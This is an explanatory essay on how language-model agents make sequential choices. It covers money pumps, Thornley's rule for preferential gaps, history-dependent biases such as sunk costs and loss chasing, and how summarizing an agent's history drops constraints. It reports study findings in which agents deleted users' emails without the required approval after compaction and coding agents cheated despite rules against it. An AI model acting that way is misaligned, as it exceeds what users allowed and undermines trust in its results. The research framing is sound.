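A language model asked to choose will usually name one of the options, so a single answer can't reveal a gap. A gap can show up in how often the model picks each option over many calls. Suppose a model picks A over A− in 98% of calls and splits evenly between A and B. If its answers come from one ranking plus independent noise, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick B over A− at least 98% of the time. A model with a gap would still split about evenly between B and A−.

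### One time in four

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses such preferences in what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent starts with A and knows that it will get up to two offers:

1. It may trade A for B.
2. If it does, it may trade B for A−.

An agent that accepts both offers pays $20 for the flat it already had. Its preferences allow both trades, since each time it lacks a preference between the two options. If it decides each time by tossing a coin, it accepts both offers with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

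Gustafsson considers this a weak form of exploitation because nothing forces the agent to accept. One time in four, the agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second, and the trader has merely exchanged B for A.

The losses can grow if the agent has no record and the offers continue. Suppose each swap between the two flats costs $20, and the agent tosses a coin in a fresh context to decide on each offer. Its preferences don't depend on its bank balance, so it faces the same gap every time. Over 100 offers, it accepts 50 and loses $1,000 on average, even though it would never knowingly trade A for A−.

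### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simple defence: never choose an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. In the pump above, accepting B means turning down A. The rule then forbids A−, so the agent keeps B. In the longer series, the agent pays at most one $20 fee, because swapping back to its first flat would leave it with that flat and less money than it started with.

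The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can predict its later choices and take them into account.

Suppose an agent with foresight turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. At least one of these must be no worse than X, or the agent would not have turned X down. If the rule forbids Y for being worse than X, the agent is left with Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, X would also be better than Z, so both options would be worse than X, which is a contradiction. The rule therefore doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, and the same reasoning covers longer series of choices.

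The second assumption matters in practice. Suppose the agent turns down A in March because it expects a better flat in April. The April flat falls through, and the agent must choose between A− and a hotel. It clearly prefers A−, but the rule forbids both because both are worse than the A it refused. A developer who used the rule would need to clear the record when a foreseen series of offers ends or changes unexpectedly.

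### Looking back and looking ahead

An agent without a record could avoid the pump by trading only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. It would keep A at the first offer and never reach the second. But this rule does worse when the second offer is an improvement. Suppose the agent can trade A for B and then B for A+, which is flat A with a $20 discount. It refuses the first trade and ends with A when it could have had A+.

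The Caprice Rule, which Thornley also defends, covers both cases by comparing whole sequences of trades. For an agent that scores options in several ways, it rules out a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest. As a result, it won't accept something worse than an option it has turned down or settle for something worse than an option it can still reach.

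| Policy | What the agent must know besides its holding and the current offer | Possible results when the second offer is A− | Possible results when the second offer is A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when neither option is preferred | Nothing | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | Nothing | A | A |
| Never take anything worse than a refused option | Refused options | A or B | A, B or A+ |
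| Caprice Rule | Refused options and coming offers | A or B | B or A+ |

Critics object that real traders rarely know what they will be offered next. Thornley replies that an agent can treat uncertain offers as lotteries. If the agent has a 50% chance of being offered A+ after trading A for B, and would accept it, the first trade amounts to exchanging A for an even chance of A+ or B. The agent may have no preference between that lottery and A.

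One critic wanted a stricter standard, on which keeping A is a mistake because the trade might lead to something better than A and could never lead to anything worse. Thornley answers that this standard produces a cycle. Write B+ and B− for slightly better and worse versions of B. Under the stricter standard, the agent must prefer

1. B to an even chance of B− or A+,
2. that lottery to A,
3. A to an even chance of A− or B+, and
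4. that second lottery to B.

In each comparison, the preferred side is better in one event and not worse in the other. An agent that followed the standard would therefore acquire cyclic preferences, which expose it to a more reliable kind of money pump.

### Gustafsson's objection

Thornley's rule lets a past refusal influence a present choice, and Gustafsson holds that it should not. Once the agent has traded A for B, A is no longer available. On his view, the loss of A is a sunk cost, and only the agent's preference between B and A− should count. By decision-tree separability, taking A− is then no more irrational than keeping B. He raises the same objection to the Conservative Approach to plans, which lets an earlier plan settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

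He says the first trade is the mistake. An agent that knows it might later choose A− should refuse to give up A, since the trade could lead to something worse than A and cannot lead to anything better. He applies this even to an agent that is certain it would keep B, and admits that this may seem puzzling.

He then constructs a second pump that exploits this caution. The agent starts with A and knows that it will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

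| Offer | Accepting gives | Cautious agent | Cautious agent with Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $20 | Accepts, because refusing might lead to A minus $40 | Refuses, because refusing can lead only to A or B |
| 2 | A minus $40 | Might accept or refuse | Refuses, because it turned down A minus $20 |
| 3 | B | Accepts, because refusing might lead to B minus $20 | Might accept or refuse |
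| 4 | B minus $20 | Might accept or refuse | Refuses, because it turned down B |
| Final result | | A minus $20 | A or B, with nothing paid |

The cautious agent pays to protect itself from its own later choices. Thornley's rule makes those choices safe, so the agent doesn't need to pay, but this works only if the agent will remember what it refused. If it expects to face each later offer in a fresh context with no record of what it refused, it has good reason to accept the first offer and lose the $20.

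A defender of the rule can answer the sunk-cost charge without rejecting separability entirely. People who honour sunk costs usually act against what they now prefer, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The agent holding B has no preference to act against. Gustafsson's principles permit it to keep B, so he would not call its choice irrational at that point, even if it always keeps B after giving up A. He can reply that a habit gives the agent no reason to keep B. That matters if the question is what rationality requires, but a developer who wants to avoid the fee only needs an agent that reliably keeps B.

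The dispute over Completeness also affects Independence, because Gustafsson's argument for the standard form of Independence assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. If agents can have gaps in their preferences without being exploitable, that argument does not apply to them. Thornley also sees a practical use for gaps. An agent with a gap between two outcomes can decline to give anything up to make one of them more likely, and he hopes to use this to design agents that won't resist being shut down.

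### The least record that will do

To follow Thornley's rule, an agent needs a record of both its trades and the offers it declined. An agent that holds B may have traded A for it or may have started with B, and the rule forbids A− only in the first case. A log of completed trades would distinguish these cases but would omit declined offers. If the agent kept A when offered B at a $20 discount, it should not later accept B at full price, but it could not work this out from its holdings or its trades.

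The record can still be short. If the agent has refused both X and something worse than X, it needs to remember only X. By transitivity, anything worse than the second option is also worse than X. For two flats offered on many different terms, two lines are enough:

- Best terms refused for flat A: no fee.
- Best terms refused for flat B: $20 discount.

The record must include the terms, because "turned down flat A" doesn't distinguish A from A−. It must also count anything the agent traded away as refused. For the rule's purposes, a model in a fresh context with these two lines in its prompt has the same information about past refusals as one that reads the full transcript. The developer would have to supply these lines again after an episodic reset.

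A stored plan can replace the list of refused options. If the developer knows every offer in advance, the software can choose one of the sequences that the Caprice Rule allows and put "accept B, then refuse all further offers" in each prompt. The agent doesn't need to know why it should refuse. The list is better suited to an agent that must choose as it goes, because the agent can still accept B or keep A at each step.

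Software outside the model could also apply the rule by comparing each proposed trade with the list and blocking any that is worse than a refused option. This is easy when the options differ only in price, because the program can compare two numbers. When they differ in other ways, the program would have to ask the model which option it prefers, and a noisy or inconsistent answer could let a bad trade through or block a good one.

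## Which biases depend on seeing past choices and outcomes?

Isolated calls can't show how a model's choices change when it reads its own record. Giving it the same decision with and without that record can. If *x* is the decision and *h* the history, the effect of the history on choosing option *a* is

*P*(*a* | *x*, *h*) − *P*(*a* | *x*).

Psychologists can't run this test on people, because people remember what they have just chosen. Researchers can run it on a model by leaving its earlier choices out of the context.

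The two probabilities can differ without any bias, because the history may contain useful information about the options. The history also makes the prompt longer, which can change a model's answers by itself. A good experiment therefore uses a history that adds no evidence, or compares the history with neutral text of similar length.

### An earlier answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this design to study choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt gave advice attributed to another model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer,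 disagreed with it or was blank. The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. Half of the second prompts showed Gemma's first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no opposing advice, Gemma never changed it. Some of the changes in the hidden version are sampling noise, because the model draws a new answer without the old one in its context. But noise doesn't explain why showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence, increasing the probability it gave that answer by 0.21 on average, even though the answer came from information still stored in the model.

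Kumaran and colleagues then varied the setup to find the cause. The table gives the share of cases in which the final answer differed from the first.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities with every latitude in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
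| o1-preview, real cities with closer alternatives | 42.6% | 18.1% |

The experimenters used invented cities to test whether text in the prompt outweighs facts stored in the weights. The bias persisted even when the prompt contained all the relevant facts. To check for copying, they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, and sometimes displayed the wrong answer as if Gemma had given it. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, but only 8.8% of its own correct ones. It was therefore rereading the question rather than just repeating the displayed answer, although it kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

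Authorship made the clearest difference. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size, the bias disappeared. A developer might be able to reduce the bias by presenting earlier decisions as someone else's, but the size of the effect may depend on the task. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 model versions rated the same text an average of only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself. In a related test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer they were given, regardless of its label.

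Hiding the first answer has a cost, because it exposes a different error. Suppose a model thinks its answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%,

so the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule recommends, on average. An adjustment of that size would take the 75% down to 27% and reverse the choice. With the first answer visible, the boost from seeing it roughly offset the overreaction, and Gemma ended up slightly overconfident.

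Sticking to an earlier answer can also save money. When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases with its earlier answer hidden and 0.7% with it visible. At a $1 fee per change, 100 such questions would cost about $35 in a fresh context and less than $1 with the earlier answer visible. An exploiter can charge for these noisy reversals, and showing the model its earlier answer prevents most of them without a majority vote.

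These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and no direct replication on 2026 models appears to have been published. Newer studies do find that earlier answers affect later ones. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model's choice entered its history after a random draw, and its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases. The same study told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing about the choice entered the transcript, so the models had no particular choice to keep.

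Seeing its own past answer can also push a model towards the opposite answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "yes" or "no" in the model's own earlier turn and then asks a different question. Within each model, the researchers found a common internal signal of having committed to an answer. When they strengthened that signal in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the second answer moved towards the opposite of the first for 96% of questions. In three models without instruction training, this happened for 0% to 21% of questions. A developer therefore can't assume that showing a model its past answers will make its next ones more consistent.

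### Money already spent

Psychologists also call the sunk-cost error escalation of commitment. The psychologist Barry Staw documented it in organisations in 1976, according to *CogBias* (2026). In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted the classic experiment for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies.

In the first study, the model acted as a company's financial executive and gave $10 million to one of two divisions. It then learned how that division performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. People typically give a failing division the most when they chose it themselves. The table shows how much of the $20 million o4-mini gave to the division that had received the first investment.

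| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more when it had made the first investment itself. This is the opposite of the human pattern, but in that case only, the model was also told that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment.

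The second study is harder to interpret. As an adviser, o4-mini never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money out of a failing division only 12.6% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a successful one. Barkett and colleagues describe its behaviour when working alone as rational cost-benefit reasoning, which fits the allocations in the first study much better than this advice.

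Two models deciding together behaved differently. In every trial, they considered a failing division and exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when the prompts described them as equals, and in 46.2% when one was a vice-president and the other an assistant. Every pair could see the earlier investment, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the discussion. Each model may have been agreeing with the other more than defending the investment.

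The last study put a single model, o4-mini, under heavy pressure. One prompt cast it as a finance executive who had championed a division for more than 20 years. The division was in decline, and the executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave this division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the stock options alone would give such a person a reason to support the division, even if they ignored everything already spent. The study also had no matching prompt without the backstory. It shows that a role can push a model towards a bad investment, but not that past spending caused the effect.

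### Describing an investment and having made one

A language model receives both kinds of past as text in the prompt, but the text usually differs in ways that could matter when the model really invested the money and when the prompt only says that it did. A real record puts the decision in the model's own turn, often with its reasons, and the next reply can build on them. A description may be a single sentence in a scenario that resembles a textbook question on sunk costs, which a model could recognise and answer correctly.

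Selection can also distort a comparison between a model that chose division A and one that inherited it. The model that chose A probably did so because of something in the company's figures, and it may choose A again for the same reason. Assigning the first investment at random breaks this link, so the comparison can make a stable preference look like a sunk-cost effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing the same model's later decisions with its earlier choice shown and hidden.

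Experiments that describe the past in the prompt have produced conflicting results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a series of scenarios with and without a sentence about money already invested. The sentence changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points in every version, compared with about 35 points for people. The scenarios also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy to find. By contrast, *CogBias* cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

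*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested search agents with something closer to a real history of past choices. The experiment filled their transcripts with tool calls that had led to dead ends, then measured how often the agents switched to a new strategy. For comparison, other transcripts contained neutral documents from the same simulated world. A Qwen model became much less likely to switch after two dead ends, while the other models showed a smaller drop or none. Recent models therefore seem to differ in how susceptible they are to sunk costs, so a developer would need to test the particular model in use.

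An agent can become less likely to switch for reasons other than trying to recover past effort. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that had just made a failed tool call. With the call and its error message in the transcript, every model became more likely to write the same call again. The study attributes this to the models' tendency to repeat the wording of the failed call, not to a failure to understand the error. Telling the models not to repeat themselves did not solve the problem.

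### Betting again after a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models for loss chasing and other signs of problem gambling by giving each $100 to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar bet returned 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. Stopping immediately would therefore have kept the most money on average.

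In the main experiment, some games fixed the stake at $10 and others let the model choose a stake of at least $5 each round. Choosing the stake raised the bankruptcy rate in all six models, from 0–3% to 5–72%. Since a model that chooses its stake can also bet more, Lee and colleagues separated the freedom to choose from the freedom to bet more in a further test of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Who set the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake |
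|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software, at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

The jump came when the model could change the size of its bets. It then made smaller bets on average, but it kept playing. Sixteen bets of about $31 have an expected loss of nearly $50, half of the starting money.

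Some of what looks like loss chasing is an effect of the shrinking balance. In the main experiment, the share of the balance that models bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss when they chose the stake, and by 10% when the stake was fixed. The 10% rise occurs because the same stake is a larger share of a smaller balance. A $10 bet is 10% of $100, and after losing it, another $10 bet is 11% of the remaining $90. Some of the 58% rise must have the same cause. But the models' explanations also mention recovering losses. In a related investment game, GPT-4o mini justified its next target by "the need to recover from the previous loss".

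The slot-machine prompt restated the initial $100, the current balance, and the stake and result of each earlier round, so the model had little to remember. After a losing streak, it also gave the number of losses in a row. All four versions in the table included this kind of history, so they measure the effect of being free to revise the stake, not the effect of seeing past losses. To test the effect of the history, a researcher could remove the list of rounds and the count of consecutive losses while keeping the balance the same. The initial $100 would also have to be removed, because comparing it with the balance reveals the loss.

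Goals also carried over from one round to the next. In the investment game, some prompts asked the model to set its own target, and each later prompt repeated the target from the round before. This roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36% of games. Models raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of the games with this instruction, counting only targets they stated outright. Repeating the target kept the plan in view, but a target can't serve as a stopping point if the model raises it whenever it gets close.

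Stating the odds plainly helped some models more than others. Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could revise their stakes, this information lowered the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would go bankrupt.

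### When the past carries information

A player who knows a slot machine's odds has nothing to learn from past outcomes, but in most markets an agent can learn from them. If an agent doesn't know what its options pay, past outcomes may be its only evidence, and without them it has to guess.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money in the long run. The researchers ran small open models with different kinds of memory. One agent read a list of past outcomes, another also kept its reasoning, and a third added short written lessons. All of them shifted towards the better decks over the first 40 rounds, and the agent with written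 lessons learned fastest. An agent that saw none of its results could have chosen the better decks more often only by luck.

An agent that can see its past choices and outcomes may still use them poorly. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the models were shown the results of both options. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. Right after B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it. One round later, they chose B almost as if the loss had not happened.

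This is a recency bias, because B's chances were the same in every round and the latest result was no more informative than any other. A rule that picks whichever option paid more last time predicted 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's. The same habit would be sensible in a market where conditions change quickly.

The format of the history also mattered. Horowitz and Plonsky either left past rounds in the chat or listed them all again in each new prompt. In one task, option B gave 8 points whenever A gave 6, and both gave nothing otherwise. Gemini chose B 96% of the time with the list and 67% with the chat. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 77% and 59%. Both formats contained the same results, so a developer can improve an agent's decisions without giving it new information.

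Agents can also stop learning too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, each time choosing between two other agents, one of which was better. The delegating agent usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that partner was the worse one. A choice-supportive bias could produce this pattern, but so could a weak tendency to explore. Telling these apart would require hiding the agent's earlier choices, which the experiment did not do.

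An error message may help an agent see which step it missed, but it also stays in the prompt and can harm later decisions. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tests this harm in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by adding failed actions to an agent's history or deleting them. Keeping the failures lowered later success, even compared with adding the same amount of other text. The best record would probably keep the lesson, for example that a drawer is locked, and drop the failed attempts to open it.

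### The same conversation or a new one

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking a model for a series of decisions. The model divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times, with a different exchange rate each time. The researchers presented the 25 problems either one by one in the same conversation or all together in a single prompt.

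Wang and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain every choice. A score of 0.8 means, roughly, that such preferences could explain the choices only if the agent wasted up to a fifth of its budget.

| Model | Risky choices, one at a time | Risky choices, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
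| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 |

The smaller models did worse when they faced all the problems at once, even though this is the obvious remedy for narrow bracketing (deciding each problem in isolation) because it lets a model consider the problems together. Seeing every decision is therefore not enough if the model can't handle them all in one reply.

Neither version used fresh contexts. In the single prompt, the model could see its earlier answers as it wrote the later ones, much as it could in the conversation. A fresh-context test would put each of the 25 problems in a separate call. If the scores stayed high, the model would have stable preferences even without seeing its earlier answers. If they fell, some of the consistency would be coming from the conversation, perhaps because the model repeats its earlier answers.

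### What a fresh context removes

A fresh context prevents all of these biases as long as the prompt reveals nothing about the past. When the prompt does describe the past, some of them return and others do not, so each bias has to be tested.

| Bias | What a fresh context must leave out | If the prompt describes the past | When the past is a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-supportive bias | The model's earlier answer | Returned when the answer was labelled as the model's own, but not when it was credited to another model | The earlier answer used evidence or work that the model no longer has |
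| Sunk costs and escalation | Money or effort already spent | Varied by model and wording | Past results help to predict future returns |
| Loss chasing | Past bets, and any earlier balance that reveals a loss | Models often kept betting when the prompt listed their losses, but no test with hidden losses isolates the cause | A smaller balance changes which risks the agent can afford |
| Recency bias | The latest outcome | Strong in two models from 2024, in both formats | Conditions change quickly |

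The last column shows why removing all history is a poor general remedy for these biases. The agent would lose useful evidence as well as the information that triggers the biases, and it would go back to reversing its decisions at random. It also couldn't follow Thornley's rule about refused options.

A developer can be more selective. Suppose an agent bought 100 shares at $50 and they now trade at $40. The developer could write "You hold 100 shares, priced at $40" in the prompt and add recent news about the company, but omit the purchase price. Taxes aside, the purchase price doesn't affect what the shares will be worth tomorrow, while the holding and the news matter. Omitting it removes the most obvious trigger for sunk-cost errors and loss chasing. However, the developer has to decide in advance which facts matter, and a price chart that includes the day of purchase could still reveal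 the loss.

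## What survives when an agent's history is summarized?

A developer who writes every prompt can leave out a purchase price and keep the news. In a long session, a summarizer, usually the same model that does the trading, automatically selects what to keep. Its summary may omit a losing streak that could lead the agent to raise its bets, but it may also omit the reason for a plan.

### When a summary replaces the history

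Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L* is the size of the context window and *α* is a fraction. Agent software typically sets *α* between 0.90 and 0.95, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Other systems use a fixed number of tokens, such as the 200,000 in OpenAI's example. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that the developer's program request each summary itself where possible, which lets it choose the moment.

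When the trigger fires, the software prompts the model to summarize its work so far. It then starts a new context containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Some systems keep more of the original wording. Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, keeps the user's original input, and Anthropic lets developers keep the last few turns.

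When a token count triggers a summary, the timing doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. Li and colleagues describe a search task in which a badly timed summary erased facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed instead. They also tracked a small Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems through 12 rounds of summaries. Answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so discarding old work helped more often than it hurt.

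Repeated summaries compound the losses because each one builds on the last. If *C* is the summarizer and *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ are successive stretches of the session, then

*S*₁ = *C*(*H*₁), *S*₂ = *C*(*S*₁ + *H*₂), *S*₃ = *C*(*S*₂ + *H*₃).

A fact missing from one summary can reappear in the next only if it comes up again in the history between them. If every summary kept a random 90% of the facts it received, about 35% of the original facts would remain after ten rounds.

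### Constraints that disappear

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured this with 20 project constraints in a simulated 88-turn conversation. Each constraint was mentioned once, in passing, and departed from common practice. For example, the software had to retry a failed request up to seven times instead of the usual three. The results are averages over five runs.

| Rounds of summarization | Total compression | Constraints kept |
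|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| One | 9 times | 91% |
| Two | 17 times | 62% |
| Three | 31 times | 46% |

After three rounds, the model kept working confidently and replaced the lost constraints with ordinary defaults. In a separate test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs and then asked about 20 of them. The model answered 40% correctly and said that it lacked the information for the rest. Those gaps showed up because the model was asked about the missing facts directly, but an agent that has lost a constraint may never be asked about it.

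The compression was severe. The whole conversation was only about 23,000 characters long, so 31-fold compression left about 740 characters, or about 37 per constraint.

Wang and colleagues tested longer histories with ConPACT, a suite that inserts a user's constraint into roughly 100,000 tokens of chat, tool use or research. After one summary, a second model checks whether the constraint is still there. On average, 17% of constraints survived. Length probably explains much of the gap from Zahn and Chana's 91%, because in one ConPACT setting about 90% of constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

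Wang and colleagues also showed that such a loss can lead an agent to act without approval. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarized. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

Summaries of real coding sessions did better. Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints from 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of instructions about what to build. An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its files, but the files don't show what it was told to leave alone. A refused offer is similar, because it doesn't change the trading account.

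### Finishing a task and choosing consistently

An agent can lose its rules and still score well. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. Across three models, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the software's instructions explicitly required keeping constraints. Yet the scores of the two models with million-token windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, barely changed when the software summarized more often. The agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules did not explain why they started.

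*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring picture of task performance. The researchers selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then resumed from the summary, with the original instructions intact and only as many actions as the successful run had left.

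The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some of the drop might have occurred without summarization, since an agent that succeeds three times can still fail on a fourth attempt. The strict limit on actions also penalised any repeated work. Salle and colleagues' agents had hours to reread their files, which may be why summaries hurt their performance less.

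The effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored.

| Point at which the run stopped | Search tasks finished | Coding tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in its files, so a later summary has less to convey than it does for a search agent, whose evidence is mostly in the conversation. Chen and colleagues conclude that, when the environment preserves the work itself, a summary mainly needs to carry "prior decisions, rejected alternatives, and unresolved next steps". A trading account is closer to the coding case because it preserves the agent's holdings, though it doesn't record the offers the agent refused.

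None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent's preferences stay consistent. ConPACT comes closest, because it puts the same two-option question to a model with the full history and with the summary. However, the user's constraint determines the right answer, so ConPACT measures whether the model obeys that constraint. To measure consistency, a researcher could adapt the test of showing and hiding an agent's record. The researcher would copy a trading session just before a summary, let one copy keep the full history and give the other only the summary, then make the same offers to both copies many times. A difference in their choices would show that the summary had changed the agent's behaviour, but not which copy was more rational.

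### A trading log before and after

In the following invented log, an agent trades on behalf of a collector and starts with print A and $600. It has a preferential gap between prints A and B, meaning that it prefers neither, even when one comes with a $20 fee. It follows Thornley's rule against taking anything worse than an option it has turned down.

| Step | What happens | Reason in the transcript | Cash afterwards |
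|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps A for B and pays a $20 fee | No preference between the prints | $580 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares at $30 each | A buyer has agreed to pay $35 a share on Friday | $280 |
| 3–5 | Loses three $40 bets on a fair coin | The bets paid even odds | $160 |
| 6 | Refuses to swap B for A for another $20 | It could have kept A without paying any fee | $160 |

The history then reaches its limit, and the model writes this summary, all of which is true: "You hold print B, 10 shares and $160 in cash. Keep the shares until Friday."

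If the offer from step 6 comes again, the agent would refuse it with the full transcript, but with the summary it has no record of turning down A, so the rule no longer stops it from accepting. If it decides by tossing a coin, half the time it pays the fee and ends up with its original print, $40 poorer than if it had never swapped.

The new transcript then shows that the agent gave up B, and the rule blocks further swaps until the next summary, so each summary can cost the agent one more fee. 56 summaries, as in Xia and colleagues' paper-trading account, would divide the session into 57 stretches, and the agent could lose up to 57 × $20 = $1,140 on the two prints.

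Leaving out the reason for the plan causes a different problem. Suppose that on Thursday someone offers to buy the shares. An agent that knows about Friday's price should refuse $33 a share and accept $40. An agent with only the summary can't tell which offer to accept. If it follows the instruction to wait, it turns down $40 and loses $50 over the ten shares. If it decides the instruction is out of date, it may accept $33 and lose $20.

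The summary also removes some temptations. The agent can't keep B merely because it paid $20 for it. Nor can it raise its stake to win back the $120 it lost on the coin, because the $160 balance alone does not reveal the losses.

| Missing from the summary | Mistake that becomes possible | Temptation that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The refused offers | Paying to return to A | Defending the earlier choice of B |
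| The $35 price on Friday | Selling too cheaply or refusing a better price | None |
| The $20 fee | Failing to notice that it is paying to go in a circle | Keeping B because it cost money |
| The three lost bets | Missing evidence about the odds, if the coin were not known to be fair | Betting more to recover the losses |

A longer summary isn't necessarily safer. A summary such as "After losing $120 on bets, you considered selling the shares" would put the losing streak back into the agent's context, and the agent might treat the sale as already decided. Chen and colleagues found this kind of error, where a summary presents a tentative idea as settled, in 56.7% of the runs that failed early.

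### Cutting, pinning and keeping a ledger

The simplest alternative to summarizing is to **cut old text**. In Li and colleagues' search tasks, GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, answered 36.6% of questions correctly with its full history, 41.5% with summaries made at a fixed threshold, and 41.2% when the software kept only the last three turns. Cutting was therefore about as good as summarizing for finding answers, but it was much worse for keeping constraints. When Wang and colleagues put a constraint at the start of each history and kept only the last five turns, almost none of the constraints survived.

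A more selective method clears only the results of old tool calls, as in Anthropic's *Context editing*. In Salle and colleagues' version, the agent can still see which tool it called and with what inputs. If a trading agent receives offers as tool results, it might later see that it refused an offer but not what the offer was.

Another option is to **pin key records** by copying them word for word into each new context. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message, extract any constraints and add them after the summary. This list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. On two-option test questions, where guessing would score 50%, models followed the constraints 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

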